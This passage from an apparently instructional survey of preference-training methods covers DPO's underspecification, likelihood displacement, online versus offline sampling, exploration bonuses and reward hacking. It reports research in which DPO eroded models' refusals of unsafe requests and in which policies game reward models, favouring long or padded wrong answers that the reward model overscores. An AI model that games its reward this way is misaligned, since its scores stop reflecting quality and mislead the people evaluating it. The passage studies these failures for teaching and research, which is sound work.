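P and Q both make A three times as probable as B, so both have a margin of 0.1 × ln 3, or 0.110. Any other policy with that ratio has the same loss, even one that gives C a probability of 96%. Q puts most of its probability on a response that nobody judged. It also makes A, the response the annotator chose, less likely than it was before training.

Asadi, Han and colleagues (2025), in *C-3DPO*, call the problem underspecified because the loss sets one condition for two probabilities. Even the rejected response's probability can rise or fall. In one of their examples, the chosen and rejected responses start with probabilities of 0.02 and 0.01, and a policy that raises them to 0.4 and 0.02 is optimal. Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, trace the underspecification to the step in the derivation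 where Z(x), the only term that involved C, cancels.

This is consistent with the proof that DPO and the two-stage pipeline share an ideal policy, because P and Q are each ideal for some reward function. P is ideal if 49% of people would prefer C to A, and Q is ideal if 53% would. With β = 0.1, that small difference determines whether C should get a fifth of the probability or three fifths, and the data contain no comparison that could show which percentage is right.

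### When the chosen response becomes less likely

Q is an example of likelihood displacement, in which the probability of the chosen response falls even though the loss improves. Razin, Malladi and colleagues introduced the term in *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024). They call displacement benign if the responses that gain probability are as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

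Displacement happens because responses share parameters. The loss allows it but doesn't require it. If A, B and C each had a separate adjustable score, plain gradient descent would reach a loss of 0.640 with A at 0.62 and C at 0.18, so A would gain and C would lose a little.

Razin and colleagues produced it in about the simplest setting possible. They gave a model a statement and trained it with DPO to prefer one single-word reply over another, using one prompt at a time. The table gives some of their results, including the largest fall during training, averaged over ten prompts.

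| Model | Chosen | Rejected | Probability of the chosen word | Words that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | No | Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Yes, and variants of No |
| Gemma 2B | No | Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | Yes, Yeah, and variants of No |
| Llama 3 8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never, and variants of Sure |
| Llama 3 8B | Yes | No | 0.99 to 0.03 | Variants of Yes |

The last row is harmless, though it looks dramatic, because the probability went to other spellings of the same word. In the other rows, the chosen and rejected words mean similar things, and some of the probability went to words with the opposite meaning. The effect also appeared without SFT and with another loss of the same type.

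The explanation starts from the last layer, where a token's score is the product of its own row of numbers and the hidden representation. Training on a pair moves the hidden representation toward the chosen token's row and away from the rejected token's row. Take made-up rows of two numbers, where the first number stands for negation: (2, 0) for No, (3, 1) for Never and (−2, 0) for Yes. No minus Never is (−1, −1). A step in that direction changes the score of No by −2, Never by −4 and Yes by +2. The margin between No and Never grows, as it should, but the step has also removed negation, so Yes gains. (In a real network, the rows change too, which pushes No back up to some extent.)

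For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score of the same form, called CHES. It sums the hidden representations over each response, takes the dot product of the two sums, and subtracts the dot product of the chosen response's sum with itself. If the sums were (2, 0) for the chosen response and (3, 1) for the rejected one, the score would be 6 − 4 = 2. They tested the score by training models on groups of 512 pairs, with different scores for each group. Chosen responses lost the most probability in the groups with the highest scores and gained probability in the groups with the lowest. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other, a more obvious measure of similarity, was not a useful predictor of these changes.

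### Refusals that disappeared

The same paper shows that displacement can undo safety training. Razin and colleagues wanted two chat models, Gemma 2B IT and Llama 3 8B Instruct, to refuse unsafe requests more often. Each model wrote two responses to every request, and a judge model marked which were refusals. If only one response was a refusal, it was labeled as preferred. Otherwise, a reward model chose between the two. Since both models already refused fairly often, over 70% of the pairs consisted of two refusals.

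After DPO, Gemma's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8%, and Llama's fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Both rates fell similarly on held-out prompts. The models had written all the responses themselves, so starting with on-policy data didn't prevent these drops.

Razin and colleagues remedied this by training only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-corrected CHES scores, which made the models refuse more often than before. Adding an SFT loss term for the chosen responses also prevented the drop, but raised refusal rates less. They point to the many models DPO has improved, and don't claim that it usually does this kind of damage.

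Throwing out 95% of the data is a lot to ask of a class, since a homework with 500 pairs would be left with 25. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) also argues against discarding difficult pairs, and reports better results from a method that keeps them and trains on them differently. Instructors may find it easier to choose pairs that clearly differ in the first place, as the Spanish and English answers at UNC Charlotte probably do. The Anthropic data in Stanford's CS336 include pairs in which both responses refuse or both comply, so a student whose model becomes less safe after DPO may have written correct code.

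### Where the probability goes

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, studied what happens to responses outside the pair. They describe a "squeezing effect", which comes from pushing down a token that is already unlikely. Suppose four tokens have probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.09 and 0.01, and one large training step pushes down the last. The step raises the score of every other token in proportion to its current probability, so the leader gains most:

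| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| After | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.002 |

The rejected token had only 0.01 of probability to lose, but the favorite gained 0.10, mostly from tokens 2 and 3. If either of these was part of a good response, that response is now less likely. Rejected responses written by another model or a person are often unlikely under the policy, so the effect should be strongest with that kind of data.

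Ren and Sutherland checked this on small Pythia and Qwen models with 5,000 pairs. During DPO, the chosen and rejected responses, several rephrasings of each and some unrelated text all became less likely while the margin kept growing. They then looked at the model's most likely token at each position of the chosen response. The total log-probability of these tokens rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data. DPO was strengthening what the model already tended to write, which could help explain why some models repeat phrases after preference training.

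Razin and colleagues dispute that squeezing alone explains displacement. They prove that in the simplified setting Ren and Sutherland analyzed, where hidden representations stay fixed, the upward push on the chosen response always keeps its probability from falling. This agrees with the calculation for separate scores above. The two accounts are reasonably compatible if similarity explains why the chosen response loses probability and squeezing explains why so much of that probability goes to responses that were already most likely.

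### What the data would have to cover

One more comparison, between A and C, would settle the three-response example. It would fix the ratio of A to C, and the three probabilities have to add up to 1. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, turn this idea into a general condition, called global coverage. They assume that the responses in the data come from the reference model. A number K must then exist such that

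π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ≤ K

for every prompt, every response and every policy that training could produce. In plain terms, any response that the policy might learn to give must have a reasonable chance of appearing in the data. Q gives C a probability of 0.6 and the reference model gives it 0.2, so K must be at least 3.

Song and colleagues prove that global coverage is sufficient for DPO. The trained policy's shortfall on the KL-penalized objective is at most proportional to K√ε, where ε is the average squared error of the implicit reward on the reference model's responses. They also prove that global coverage is necessary, using an example much like A, B and C, except that the reference model never gives the third response. If the implicit reward is just 0.01 too low for the other two and β = 0.1, their probabilities end up almost 10% too low, and the third response gets the difference.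 The KL divergence is then infinite, however well the policy fits the data.

Online reinforcement learning needs a weaker condition because it can limit how far the policy drifts from the reference model. It computes the KL penalty on responses sampled from the policy, so a policy that starts producing C is penalized. The reward model's scores also stay within some range, say from −R to R. The best policy must do at least as well on the objective as the reference model, which has zero KL penalty, and it can gain at most 2R in reward. Its KL divergence therefore can't exceed 2R / β. Coverage has to hold only for policies within that distance.

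A student could not check either condition on a real data set. The reference model must give some of the 10^50 possible ten-token sequences a probability of 10^−50 or less, so K could be enormous. The online guarantee can also be weak, because with scores between −1 and 1 and β = 0.1, the KL limit is 20, which allows very large ratios. A reward model trained on nothing like C may also score it inaccurately. The theorems are more useful for explaining why the methods differ than for predicting how well either will do.

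*Gradient Imbalance in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) disputes this argument. It proves that if the reference model gives a response zero probability, DPO training leaves it at zero. So training wouldn't produce a policy like the one in Song and colleagues' proof, even though such a policy can fit the data. This result matters less for real language models, which give nearly every response at least a tiny probability. In a toy experiment in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024), DPO raised the probability of one response outside the data from 0.11 to 0.23. The 2025 paper also attributes PPO's advantage to the pull toward the reference model, which is close to Song and colleagues' own explanation.

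### What to plot

Students can't detect displacement from the curves they usually watch. The next table shows the pair from the worked DPO example with 10 subtracted from both of the policy's log-probabilities.

| | Original policy | Both lowered by 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of the chosen response | −60 | −70 |
| Log-probability of the rejected response | −55 | −65 |
| Margin | 0.3 | 0.3 |
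| Loss | 0.554 | 0.554 |
| Correct by implicit reward? | Yes | Yes |
| Correct by raw log-probability? | No | No |
| Probability of the chosen response compared with the reference model | 55 times as high | About 1/400 as high |

The loss, the margin and both kinds of accuracy depend only on differences between the two responses, so they stay the same when both log-probabilities fall by the same amount. To see such a fall, students need to plot the chosen and rejected log-probabilities as separate curves and mark where each started. In his lecture, Lambert shows a run with a 1-billion-parameter Olmo model in which the margin widens while the chosen log-probability drifts down.

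A short training run may miss the fall in the chosen responses' likelihood. In *ACPO* (2026), which trained models on images and text, the implicit reward of the chosen responses rose briefly under DPO and declined markedly only after step 1,000. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found the same average fall on held-out test pairs. Some individual responses in that experiment became more likely, so a histogram would be useful alongside the average.

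*Rethinking DPO* (2025) plots the log of the combined probability of the chosen and rejected responses, which declined steadily under DPO. This is the right quantity in principle, but for long responses it almost equals the higher of the two responses' log probabilities. For example, if those are −60 and −55, the log of the combined probability is −54.99.

Students would probably learn more from Ren and Sutherland's curve for the model's most likely tokens. The program already computes a log-probability for every token at each position, so it only has to take the highest at each position and add them up. If that curve rises while the chosen and rejected curves fall, the model is concentrating probability on the tokens it already ranks highest. Students still have to generate responses before and after training and read them to find out whether those tokens make good responses.

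### Harmless displacement and changes to the loss

A fall in the chosen response's probability during training doesn't prove that something has gone wrong. Im and colleagues looked at individual tokens in a Llama 3.1 8B model trained with DPO. Most tokens' log-probabilities changed by less than 2.5, but that of the worst token in a response typically fell by around 10. A drop of 10 in one token makes the whole response about 22,000 times less likely, even if the model would still write nearly the same thing with one word changed. They offer this as the reason DPO can improve a model's responses while lowering the probability of the chosen ones.

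Displacement can be a sign that a model has learned what it should. If the data compare poor summaries with mediocre ones, a model may learn that accuracy matters, and it should then shift probability from both to an excellent summary outside the data. Song and colleagues simulated this with 100 responses, each described by 16 features, and 10,000 comparisons among 50 of them. DPO and online reinforcement learning both made the preferred responses less likely on average and made the best response, which was not in the data, more likely.

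In a second simulation, they removed the features, so that a comparison taught the policy nothing about other responses. DPO then raised the average probability of the unseen responses, with no way of telling good from bad. (Plain gradient descent from equal probabilities can't have this effect, so the optimizer or the starting policy probably played a part.)

*A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) points out that displacement is much more likely to do harm on math and reasoning problems, where few responses are correct. A CS336 student whose model scores lower on grade-school math after DPO could check the chosen curve before blaming a general alignment tax. The evidence is less clear for open-ended chat, and Lambert writes in his textbook that the exact impact "is not well known".

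Researchers have proposed many ways to reduce displacement. Ren and Sutherland kept the DPO loss unchanged but first ran SFT on the rejected responses as well as the chosen ones, to make the rejected ones more likely before DPO began. The resulting model was slightly worse before DPO, but after four passes of DPO it beat the ordinary version in 69% of comparisons judged by ChatGPT and 60% of those judged by Claude.

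Song and colleagues added a KL penalty on freshly sampled responses to the DPO loss. This requires generating responses, but no reward model or new labels. With a 2.8-billion-parameter model on Reddit summaries, the penalty reduced the KL divergence from 69 to 49 and raised the win rate from 44% to 50.5%. They acknowledge that PPO still did better.

Other variants add a penalty that needs no sampling. Im and colleagues penalize changes in the combined length-adjusted probability of the chosen and rejected responses. For Llama 3.1 8B, they report a relative improvement of more than 20% on AlpacaEval and more than 9% on general benchmarks. One version of C-3DPO penalizes changes in the product of the two probabilities.

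Either penalty would rule out policy Q in the three-response example. If A and B must keep their combined probability of 0.8 and A must be three times as likely as B, the result is policy P, with C at 0.2. If the product of their probabilities must instead stay at 0.16, with the same ratio, A gets 0.69, B gets 0.23 and C gets only 0.08. The penalties give C different probabilities because each replaces missing evidence with an assumption. If C is actually the best of the three responses, both keep the model from writing it more often.

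## Sampling from the model during training

In the example with responses A, B and C, policy Q produced C 60% of the time even though nobody had judged it. Anyone who sampled a few responses from Q would have seen C and could have scored it. Ordinary DPO never samples from the policy during training, however much the policy changes.

### One online step

Online methods repeat the loop from InstructGPT's second stage. They sample responses from the current policy, score them and update the policy. In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) write this loop as a general algorithm that also covers offline methods, which use stored responses instead of sampling new ones.

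Policy Q gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6. In this example, C is a fluent wrong answer. Four samples might be A, C, C and C. The scorer gives 1 to A and −1 to each C. RLOO compares each score with the average of the other three, so A gets an advantage of 2 and each C gets −0.67. The update makes A more likely and C less likely.

The DPO loss can use the same samples, with A as the chosen response and C as the rejected one. With β = 0.1 and the same reference model as before, Q has a margin of −0.14 on this pair and a loss of 0.765. That is worse than the 0.693 of an untrained policy, although Q's loss on the original pair, A against B, was 0.640. Q favors C over A more than the reference model does, and this error could not show up in the original pair because C was not in it. If C had been the best answer, the same step would have made it more likely.

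Sampling also focuses training on the policy's most common mistakes, because they appear most often in the samples. A preference pair from a fixed dataset may correct a mistake that the policy never makes or has stopped making during training.

However, the scores may contain no new human judgment. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) points out that in the usual pipeline the reward model learns from the same pairs that DPO would use. If no pair resembles C, the reward model's score for C is a guess. It is therefore not obvious that online training should do better, and much of the research is about why it usually does.

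### Loss, responses and exploration

Comparisons of DPO with PPO usually change the loss and the source of the responses together. Discussions of them also bring in exploration, which means deliberately trying responses that the policy would seldom write. These are separate choices:

| Method | Loss | Responses | Deliberate exploration? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | DPO | Fixed | No |
| Semi-online DPO | DPO | Refreshed at intervals | No |
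| Online DPO | DPO | Fresh at each update | No |
| PPO, RLOO, GRPO | Policy gradient | Fresh, or nearly so | No |
| Exploratory Preference Optimization (XPO) | DPO plus a bonus | Fresh | Yes |

A policy-gradient loss changes the log-probability of each sampled response in proportion to its advantage. The samples must come from the current policy or a very recent one, though PPO's clipping allows slightly older ones. The DPO loss can use responses from any source, because no term in it depends on where the two responses came from.

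Shangmin Guo and colleagues proposed online DPO in 2024, about a year after DPO. At each step, the current policy generates two responses to a prompt, a judge picks the better one, and the program updates the policy with the DPO loss. The judge can be a person, a reward model or a larger language model. A student who has already written the DPO loss could reuse it unchanged.

### DPO against PPO in 2024

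Two direct comparisons came out within a few months of each other. The earlier, *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, starts with a theorem. If PPO perfectly optimizes a reward model that fits the pairs as well as possible, the resulting policy also has the lowest possible DPO loss, because its implicit reward matches the reward model's scores up to a constant for each prompt. The converse is false. The paper's counterexample, much like the one from Song and colleagues, includes a third response that the reference model never gives. A policy can give this response 90% of the time and still have the lowest possible DPO loss, but PPO can't produce that policy.

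The theorem is weaker than it sounds because the two sets of solutions differ only when a probability is exactly zero, which real language models hardly ever assign. Even when the sets are the same, DPO and PPO can reach different solutions within them, but the theorem doesn't establish which ones.

On Anthropic's HH data with Llama 2 7B, GPT-4 preferred PPO's responses in 42% of comparisons and DPO's in 30%, with the rest tied. In iterative DPO, the model writes new responses, a reward model labels them, and another round of DPO begins. GPT-4 still preferred PPO to this version, by 36% to 28%.

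On a safety data set, DPO produced safe responses only 55.4% of the time when it started from a model trained on general instructions. Extra SFT on the safe responses in the preference data raised this to 71.8%. Four rounds of iterative DPO then reached 99.9%, about the same as PPO, but its responses remained much less helpful than PPO's.

The most dramatic result was on CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems. The 34-billion-parameter SFT model solved 15.2% of the test problems. PPO raised that to 22.4%, while iterative DPO lowered it to 3.2%. DPO on the data set's own correct and incorrect programs lowered it to zero, and the resulting model often wrote meaningless snippets.

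A fall from 15.2% to zero looks more like a failed run than a measurement of what DPO can do. The basic version of PPO also failed at first, scoring 18.0% on the introductory problems of another programming benchmark, where the SFT model scored 38.6%. PPO reached 44.4% after the researchers normalized the advantages, used much larger batches and let the reference model slowly follow the policy. DPO may have needed its own changes. PPO also received its rewards from test cases, so these results are weak evidence about learning from human preferences.

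Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, found a much smaller difference. Starting from Tülu 2 13B, they trained one model with DPO and another with PPO on each of five preference data sets. The PPO runs used a reward model fitted to the same pairs, and took their prompts from the same data. PPO had the higher average over 11 benchmarks every time, but by only 0.1 to 1.2 points, with a mean of 0.7. It scored 2.9 points higher than DPO in coding, 2.3 higher in safety and 1.3 higher in reasoning, but 2.5 lower in truthfulness.

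The choice of preference data mattered far more. When Ivison and colleagues ran DPO on 14 data sets, the average score ranged from 51.5 to 61.0, compared with 56.8 before preference training. The worst data set consisted of votes by users of Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing models, and training on it cut the safety score from 91.8 to 58.1. They rank preference data as most important, followed by the algorithm, the reward model and the prompts for PPO. Replacing a 13-billion-parameter reward model with a 70-billion-parameter one improved grade-school math by five points, but the overall average by only 0.6.

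An instructor could reasonably conclude that choosing good preference pairs matters more than choosing between DPO and PPO. Neither comparison shows how much of PPO's lead comes from its loss and how much comes from sampling the model during training.

### The same loss with fixed and fresh responses

To separate the two, Tang and colleagues used the same loss throughout. They chose IPO, a relative of DPO that aims for a fixed gap between the two responses instead of an ever larger one. Their policies had 770 million parameters, and an 11-billion-parameter preference model stood in for human judges. On all four data sets, online training reached a higher peak win rate than offline training, and it generally did better at the same KL divergence from the SFT model. The result is more convincing because they tried several settings for the offline runs and only one for the online runs.

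They then saved every batch from an online run and trained a second policy on them offline, in the original order. The second policy went through the same updates and ended up the same, apart from small numerical differences between runs. Shuffling the batches slightly did no harm, but heavier shuffling removed most of the advantage on every data set except the one from Chatbot Arena.

This result helps clarify what "online" means. The shuffled data contained every response the online run had learned from, so wide coverage was not enough. The responses also had to arrive when the policy was likely to write them. The squeezing effect that Ren and Sutherland describe may be part of the reason, since lowering the probability of a response the policy no longer writes mostly raises the probability of its most likely responses. Consistent with this, when Tang and colleagues switched to a loss that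 only imitates the better response, the shuffled data worked about as well as online training.

High-quality responses didn't help much either if they came from the wrong stage of training. Pairs written entirely by the finished online policy produced only a slight improvement, even though that policy was much better than the SFT model. Pairs with at least one response from the SFT model worked better, because they were close to what the policy wrote at the start of training. The gap between online and offline training narrowed slowly as policies got larger.

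Tajwar and colleagues looked for conditions under which sampling from a recent policy stops helping. In one set of experiments, the true reward depended only on response length, and they used PPO to train the policy against a reward model learned from preference pairs. They varied how many responses they collected before switching to a newer policy for sampling. When the reward was highest for the shortest possible responses, which the starting model seldom produced, fresher samples led to faster progress and better results. When the best length was 203 tokens, the average in the data, fresher samples made almost no difference. Their advantage was largest when the preference data also differed from what the starting model wrote.

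They also tested DPO trained on fresh samples. This version beat both offline DPO and PPO when the starting model rarely produced the best responses, and all the methods did about equally well when it produced them often. Length is an artificial goal, but using it meant the researchers knew the true reward exactly.

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) made the most direct comparison for larger models in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*. They started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and varied the number of updates between refreshes of the model that writes the responses. Online DPO refreshed it after every update, and offline DPO never did, so its responses always came from the starting model. For math, a program checked the answers. For chat, an existing 8-billion-parameter reward model scored the responses, and the highest- and lowest-scoring ones formed a pair.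 The table gives the math-trained models' accuracy and the chat-trained models' benchmark scores.

| | MATH500 | AlpacaEval, judged by GPT-4 | Arena-Hard, judged by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| DPO, refreshed every 10 updates | 57.2 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

Online DPO and GRPO performed about equally well. GRPO did better on Arena-Hard and worse on AlpacaEval, and the difference in math was within the margin of error. Both clearly outperformed offline DPO. In math, refreshing every 100 updates was enough to reach 58.9%, but the same interval made chat training unstable.

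Lanchantin and colleagues also tried a DPO loss that used every pairing of a correct and an incorrect solution, and another that added the GRPO loss. Neither made a substantial difference. With fresh samples, the choice of loss hardly seemed to matter. These results come from one starting model, and the runs used 40 data-center GPUs, so they are better evidence about the methods than about what a class could reproduce.

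They also make it less likely that iterative DPO failed on programming problems because of a general weakness in the loss. Online DPO learned well from feedback based on checking math answers, which is similar to feedback from running test cases.

### How fresh samples can help without new judgments

In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) try to explain the advantage of online training, but first prove that it shouldn't exist under ideal conditions. If the reward model and the policy can represent exactly the same rewards, and training finds the best solution each time, the two-stage pipeline and DPO produce the same policy, regardless of the number of pairs or their coverage. This is because training a reward model can lose information from the pairs but can't add any, and neither can sampling from the policy.

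They then trained Pythia models to summarize Reddit posts, using the DPO loss throughout. For the online version, the policy generated 25 summaries of each post, a reward model fitted to the original pairs ranked them, and the best and worst became a new pair. Although this was only one round of fresh samples, much less than a full online run, the online models' win rate, as judged by GPT-4o, was 10 to 12 points higher than offline DPO's. The gap stayed roughly constant when they used less preference data.

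Swamy and colleagues went through the usual explanations:

| Possible explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Online DPO trains for longer | Same number of updates for both | Gap remained |
| Online DPO stays closer to the reference model | Same kind of KL regularization for both | Gap remained |
| Extra samples make the policy easier to optimize | Nearly three times as many training examples | Almost no further gain |
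| Reward models make better use of varied data | Pairs only from the SFT model | A round of online DPO still improved the offline DPO model |
| Reward models judge unfamiliar responses better | Compared explicit and implicit rewards | True, but they were also better on familiar ones |

The last row doesn't fully answer the question, because the explicit and implicit rewards were learned from the same pairs and the same starting network. Something else must make the explicit reward easier to learn.

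Their answer is that checking is often easier than generating. In their example of a maze, checking a route only requires seeing whether it reaches the exit without going through a wall, while producing one requires knowing which way to turn at every junction. A reward model only has to check, so it can learn more from a limited number of pairs. Training the policy on fresh samples then uses what the reward model has learned to improve the policy's writing. DPO has to learn the harder skill directly from the pairs. Shi and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by noting that a policy must choose well at every token.

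If this explanation is right, the advantage should disappear on tasks where checking is as hard as generating. They tested two such tasks. The first was writing two-word summaries, which require little planning, and online DPO gained at most about one point. In the second, the score counted how many words from a human-written summary appeared in the same order in the model's summary. A reward model would have to know the human summary to compute this score, and a policy that knew it could copy it. Online DPO gained nothing on this task, although there was still room to improve, since another pass of offline DPO helped slightly.

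The two-word test is not decisive, because other explanations also predict a smaller gap. Short responses leave less room for errors to build up and for the policy to drift away from the data. The word-matching test separates the explanations better. Its pairs came from the policy's own samples, but that alone doesn't remove the benefit of online training, which still helped in the experiment with only SFT responses, where the pairs also came from the policy. Swamy and colleagues also found that a much smaller reward model picked summaries almost as well as one the size of the policy, as expected if judging summaries is simple.

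The paper claims only that this hypothesis has the least evidence against it. The hypothesis also suggests that the reward model and sampling, which DPO students miss, are connected. The reward model learns something from the preference pairs that DPO misses, but the policy has to generate new responses to benefit from it.

### How much good fixed data can do

A defender of DPO could reply that most of the trouble comes from bad preference pairs. If the responses in the pairs are good, varied and close to what the model writes, fresh samples may add little.

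Ivison and colleagues' results support this, since the gap between the best and worst data sets was over ten times PPO's average lead. Tajwar and colleagues' experiments in which the best responses were already common support it too. Swamy and colleagues also found that when GPT-4o labeled samples from the SFT model, offline DPO on those pairs did about as well as one round of online DPO from the same starting point.

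The table from Lanchantin and colleagues gives a rough measure of how much such data can achieve. They ran offline DPO on the starting model's own responses, using the same scorer as in the online runs, so the data were about as suitable as fixed data can be at the start of training. Offline DPO achieved about half of online DPO's gains, with 56% on MATH500 and 46% on both AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard.

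Even that may understate what fixed human pairs can do relative to the standard pipeline. The answer checker and the chat reward model gave the online runs outside information about new responses. In the experiments by Ivison and colleagues, PPO's reward model learned only from the original pairs, and PPO's average lead was small. That average included factual knowledge, which hardly changed with either method. On AlpacaEval 2 alone, PPO led by 3.4 points.

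The length of training matters too, because pairs sampled from the starting model stay close to what the model would currently write for a while. In the math experiments, refreshing the pairs every 100 updates worked as well as refreshing them at every update, and many homework runs are probably not much longer than 100 updates. A short DPO exercise on the model's own responses might therefore lose very little by not refreshing them. But most homework pairs come from other models or from people, so they can be a poor match for the model from the first update.

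### Why ordinary sampling explores little

Fresh samples reflect the policy's current behavior, so they seldom include a good response that the policy almost never produces. If the best answer to a prompt has a probability of 1 in 10,000, a batch of 25 samples has about a 0.25% chance of including it. An online method cannot directly reward that answer unless it is sampled.

Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, call this passive exploration and prove that it can be extremely slow. Their example has only two possible responses, and the reference model gives the better one a very small probability. Online DPO collects one pair per round. With some fixed probability, it stays at least 1/8 below the best possible value of the KL-penalized objective for

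½ e^(1/(8β)) rounds

That is 6 rounds for β = 0.05, 259 for β = 0.02 and about 134,000 for β = 0.01. The usual β of 0.1 is just outside the range the proof covers, although how small a β is depends on the scale of the rewards. A small β allows the best policy to be far from the reference model, but doesn't help training find good responses there. Xie and colleagues note that PPO has the same problem, because it also samples from its own policy.

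Online training can make exploration worse over time. In their math experiments, Lanchantin and colleagues found that the policy's next-token probabilities became much more concentrated in every online and semi-online run, so its samples probably became more alike. They added a reward for keeping the probabilities spread out, but had trouble keeping the spread stable.

XPO changes online DPO in two places. For each prompt, one response comes from the current policy and the other from the reference model. The loss also gets an extra term:

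loss = DPO loss on all pairs so far + α Σ log π(ỹ | x)

where ỹ is the response from the reference model in each pair, and α is a small positive number. Minimizing this term lowers the probability of responses that the reference model already writes, which leaves more for everything else.

Policies P and Q had the same DPO loss of 0.640 on the original pair. Suppose B came from the reference model and α is 0.01. P gives B a probability of 0.2, so its total is 0.640 + 0.01 × ln 0.2, or 0.624. Q gives B a probability of only 0.1, so its total is 0.617. The bonus therefore favors Q, which produces the unjudged response more often.

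With fixed data, Q would be a gamble that nobody checks. In XPO, later rounds will probably include C, and a judge will compare it with another response. If C is bad, the DPO part of the loss lowers its probability again. If C is good, the policy has found a response that it would otherwise have written much less often.

The bonus is based on optimism in the face of uncertainty. In the DPO derivation, the reward equals the implicit reward plus β log Z(x), where Z(x) is larger when a prompt has better responses available. For a given reward, a lower implicit reward on familiar responses means a higher Z(x). The bonus therefore favors policies that imply better responses exist beyond the familiar ones, and new samples test whether they do.

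The term has no lower limit, so a large α could drive the probability of familiar responses toward zero whatever their quality. The guarantee for XPO assumes a cap on how far the policy's probabilities can move from the reference model's, and α shrinks as the planned number of rounds grows. Under these conditions, the number of samples needed depends on how well the best possible data set could cover the policies under consideration, rather than on how well the reference model covers them, and it no longer depends directly on e^(1/β). In a preliminary experiment, XPO matched DPO variants that lack such a bonus while using significantly less preference data. This result is encouraging, but the theoretical case for XPO is so far much stronger than the experimental one.

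### What DPO loses and what fixed data loses

The DPO loss itself seems to hurt performance little, since online DPO kept up with GRPO and sometimes beat it. In principle the loss discards information, because it uses only which of two responses is better, whereas a policy-gradient loss also uses how much better it is. Students who use DPO don't practice turning scores into advantages, a skill they will need to understand RLOO, GRPO or PPO.

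A student who trains only on stored pairs gets no feedback on the model's new mistakes and can't apply a KL penalty to the responses the model currently writes. These limitations come from using fixed data rather than from DPO, since the same loss works with fresh samples.

Neither the standard PPO pipeline nor DPO includes deliberate exploration, so a course that replaces PPO with DPO doesn't lose it. An instructor who wants to teach exploration has to add it, whichever method the course uses.

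Fresh samples need a score, and for open-ended writing that usually means bringing back a reward model or using a larger language model as the judge. The policy then learns from those scores, including the mistaken ones.

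## Reward hacking with and without a reward model

A reward model's mistakes do more damage when answers are optimized for high scores. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives an example using the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" A language model wrote many answers, and a small reward model scored them. The highest-scoring of ten answers was "A sponge", at 0.23. The highest-scoring of a hundred was a description of a tornado, at 0.90. A much larger reward model, used in place of human judges, gave the sponge 0.48 and the tornado −0.34.

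This is a small example of reward hacking, since the measured reward rose while the answer got worse. The two-stage pipeline makes such failures visible because it produces that measured reward, which PPO students log at every step and can compare with the opinion of a human or another model. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) notes that training against a fixed reward model almost always raises the score it assigns, but does not always improve true quality. Some gap between reward and quality is normal. Over-optimization begins when quality starts to fall while the reward keeps rising.

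### How a small bias becomes a long answer

Length is the best-studied example of reward hacking in preference learning. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) traced the effect of length from the preference pairs to the trained policy, using Llama 7B with low-rank adapters and three data sets.

| | WebGPT (long answers to questions) | Stack (technical questions) | RLCD (dialogue) |
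|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the chosen response is the longer one | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Reward model accuracy | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Correlation between reward and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average tokens before PPO | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens after PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

The WebGPT pairs are only slightly biased toward longer responses, but the reward model exaggerated the bias. Singhal and colleagues traced this to how the model learned. It stayed unsure about most pairs and became confident mainly about those where the longer response had won. Its confident mistakes were overwhelmingly on pairs where the shorter response had won. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) had already found a similar bias in a reward model for summaries. When an edit improved a summary by shortening it,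 humans preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time and the reward model only 62.6%.

The policy then learns from these scores. In the RM-Bench example about Schrödinger's cat, the correct answer scored 4.48, a wrong one 4.47 and a padded wrong one 4.66. If a policy sampled all three, RLOO would give them advantages of about −0.09, −0.10 and +0.19. The update would make the correct answer less likely and the padded wrong answer more likely. The next batch would contain more padded answers. The policy would therefore drift toward lengths that were rare in the reward model's training data, where the reward model's scores are least reliable.

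Singhal and colleagues measured how much of the reward gain came from length by grouping responses into 20-token length ranges and comparing rewards before and after PPO within each group. On WebGPT, almost none of the gain remained within groups. They also replaced the reward model with a formula that scored only how close a response came to a target length. A simulated panel of judges preferred the resulting policy to the SFT model 56% of the time, compared with 58% for ordinary PPO.

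The length-only policy had apparently learned something besides length that the judges liked. It averaged 118 tokens on WebGPT, while picking the longest of eight SFT responses gave an average of 141 tokens but won only 48% of comparisons. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty discouraged repetition, so the policy had to fill the space with more description. Longer answers after PPO therefore warrant a closer look, but they don't prove that quality fell.

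### Measuring quality with a stand-in for people

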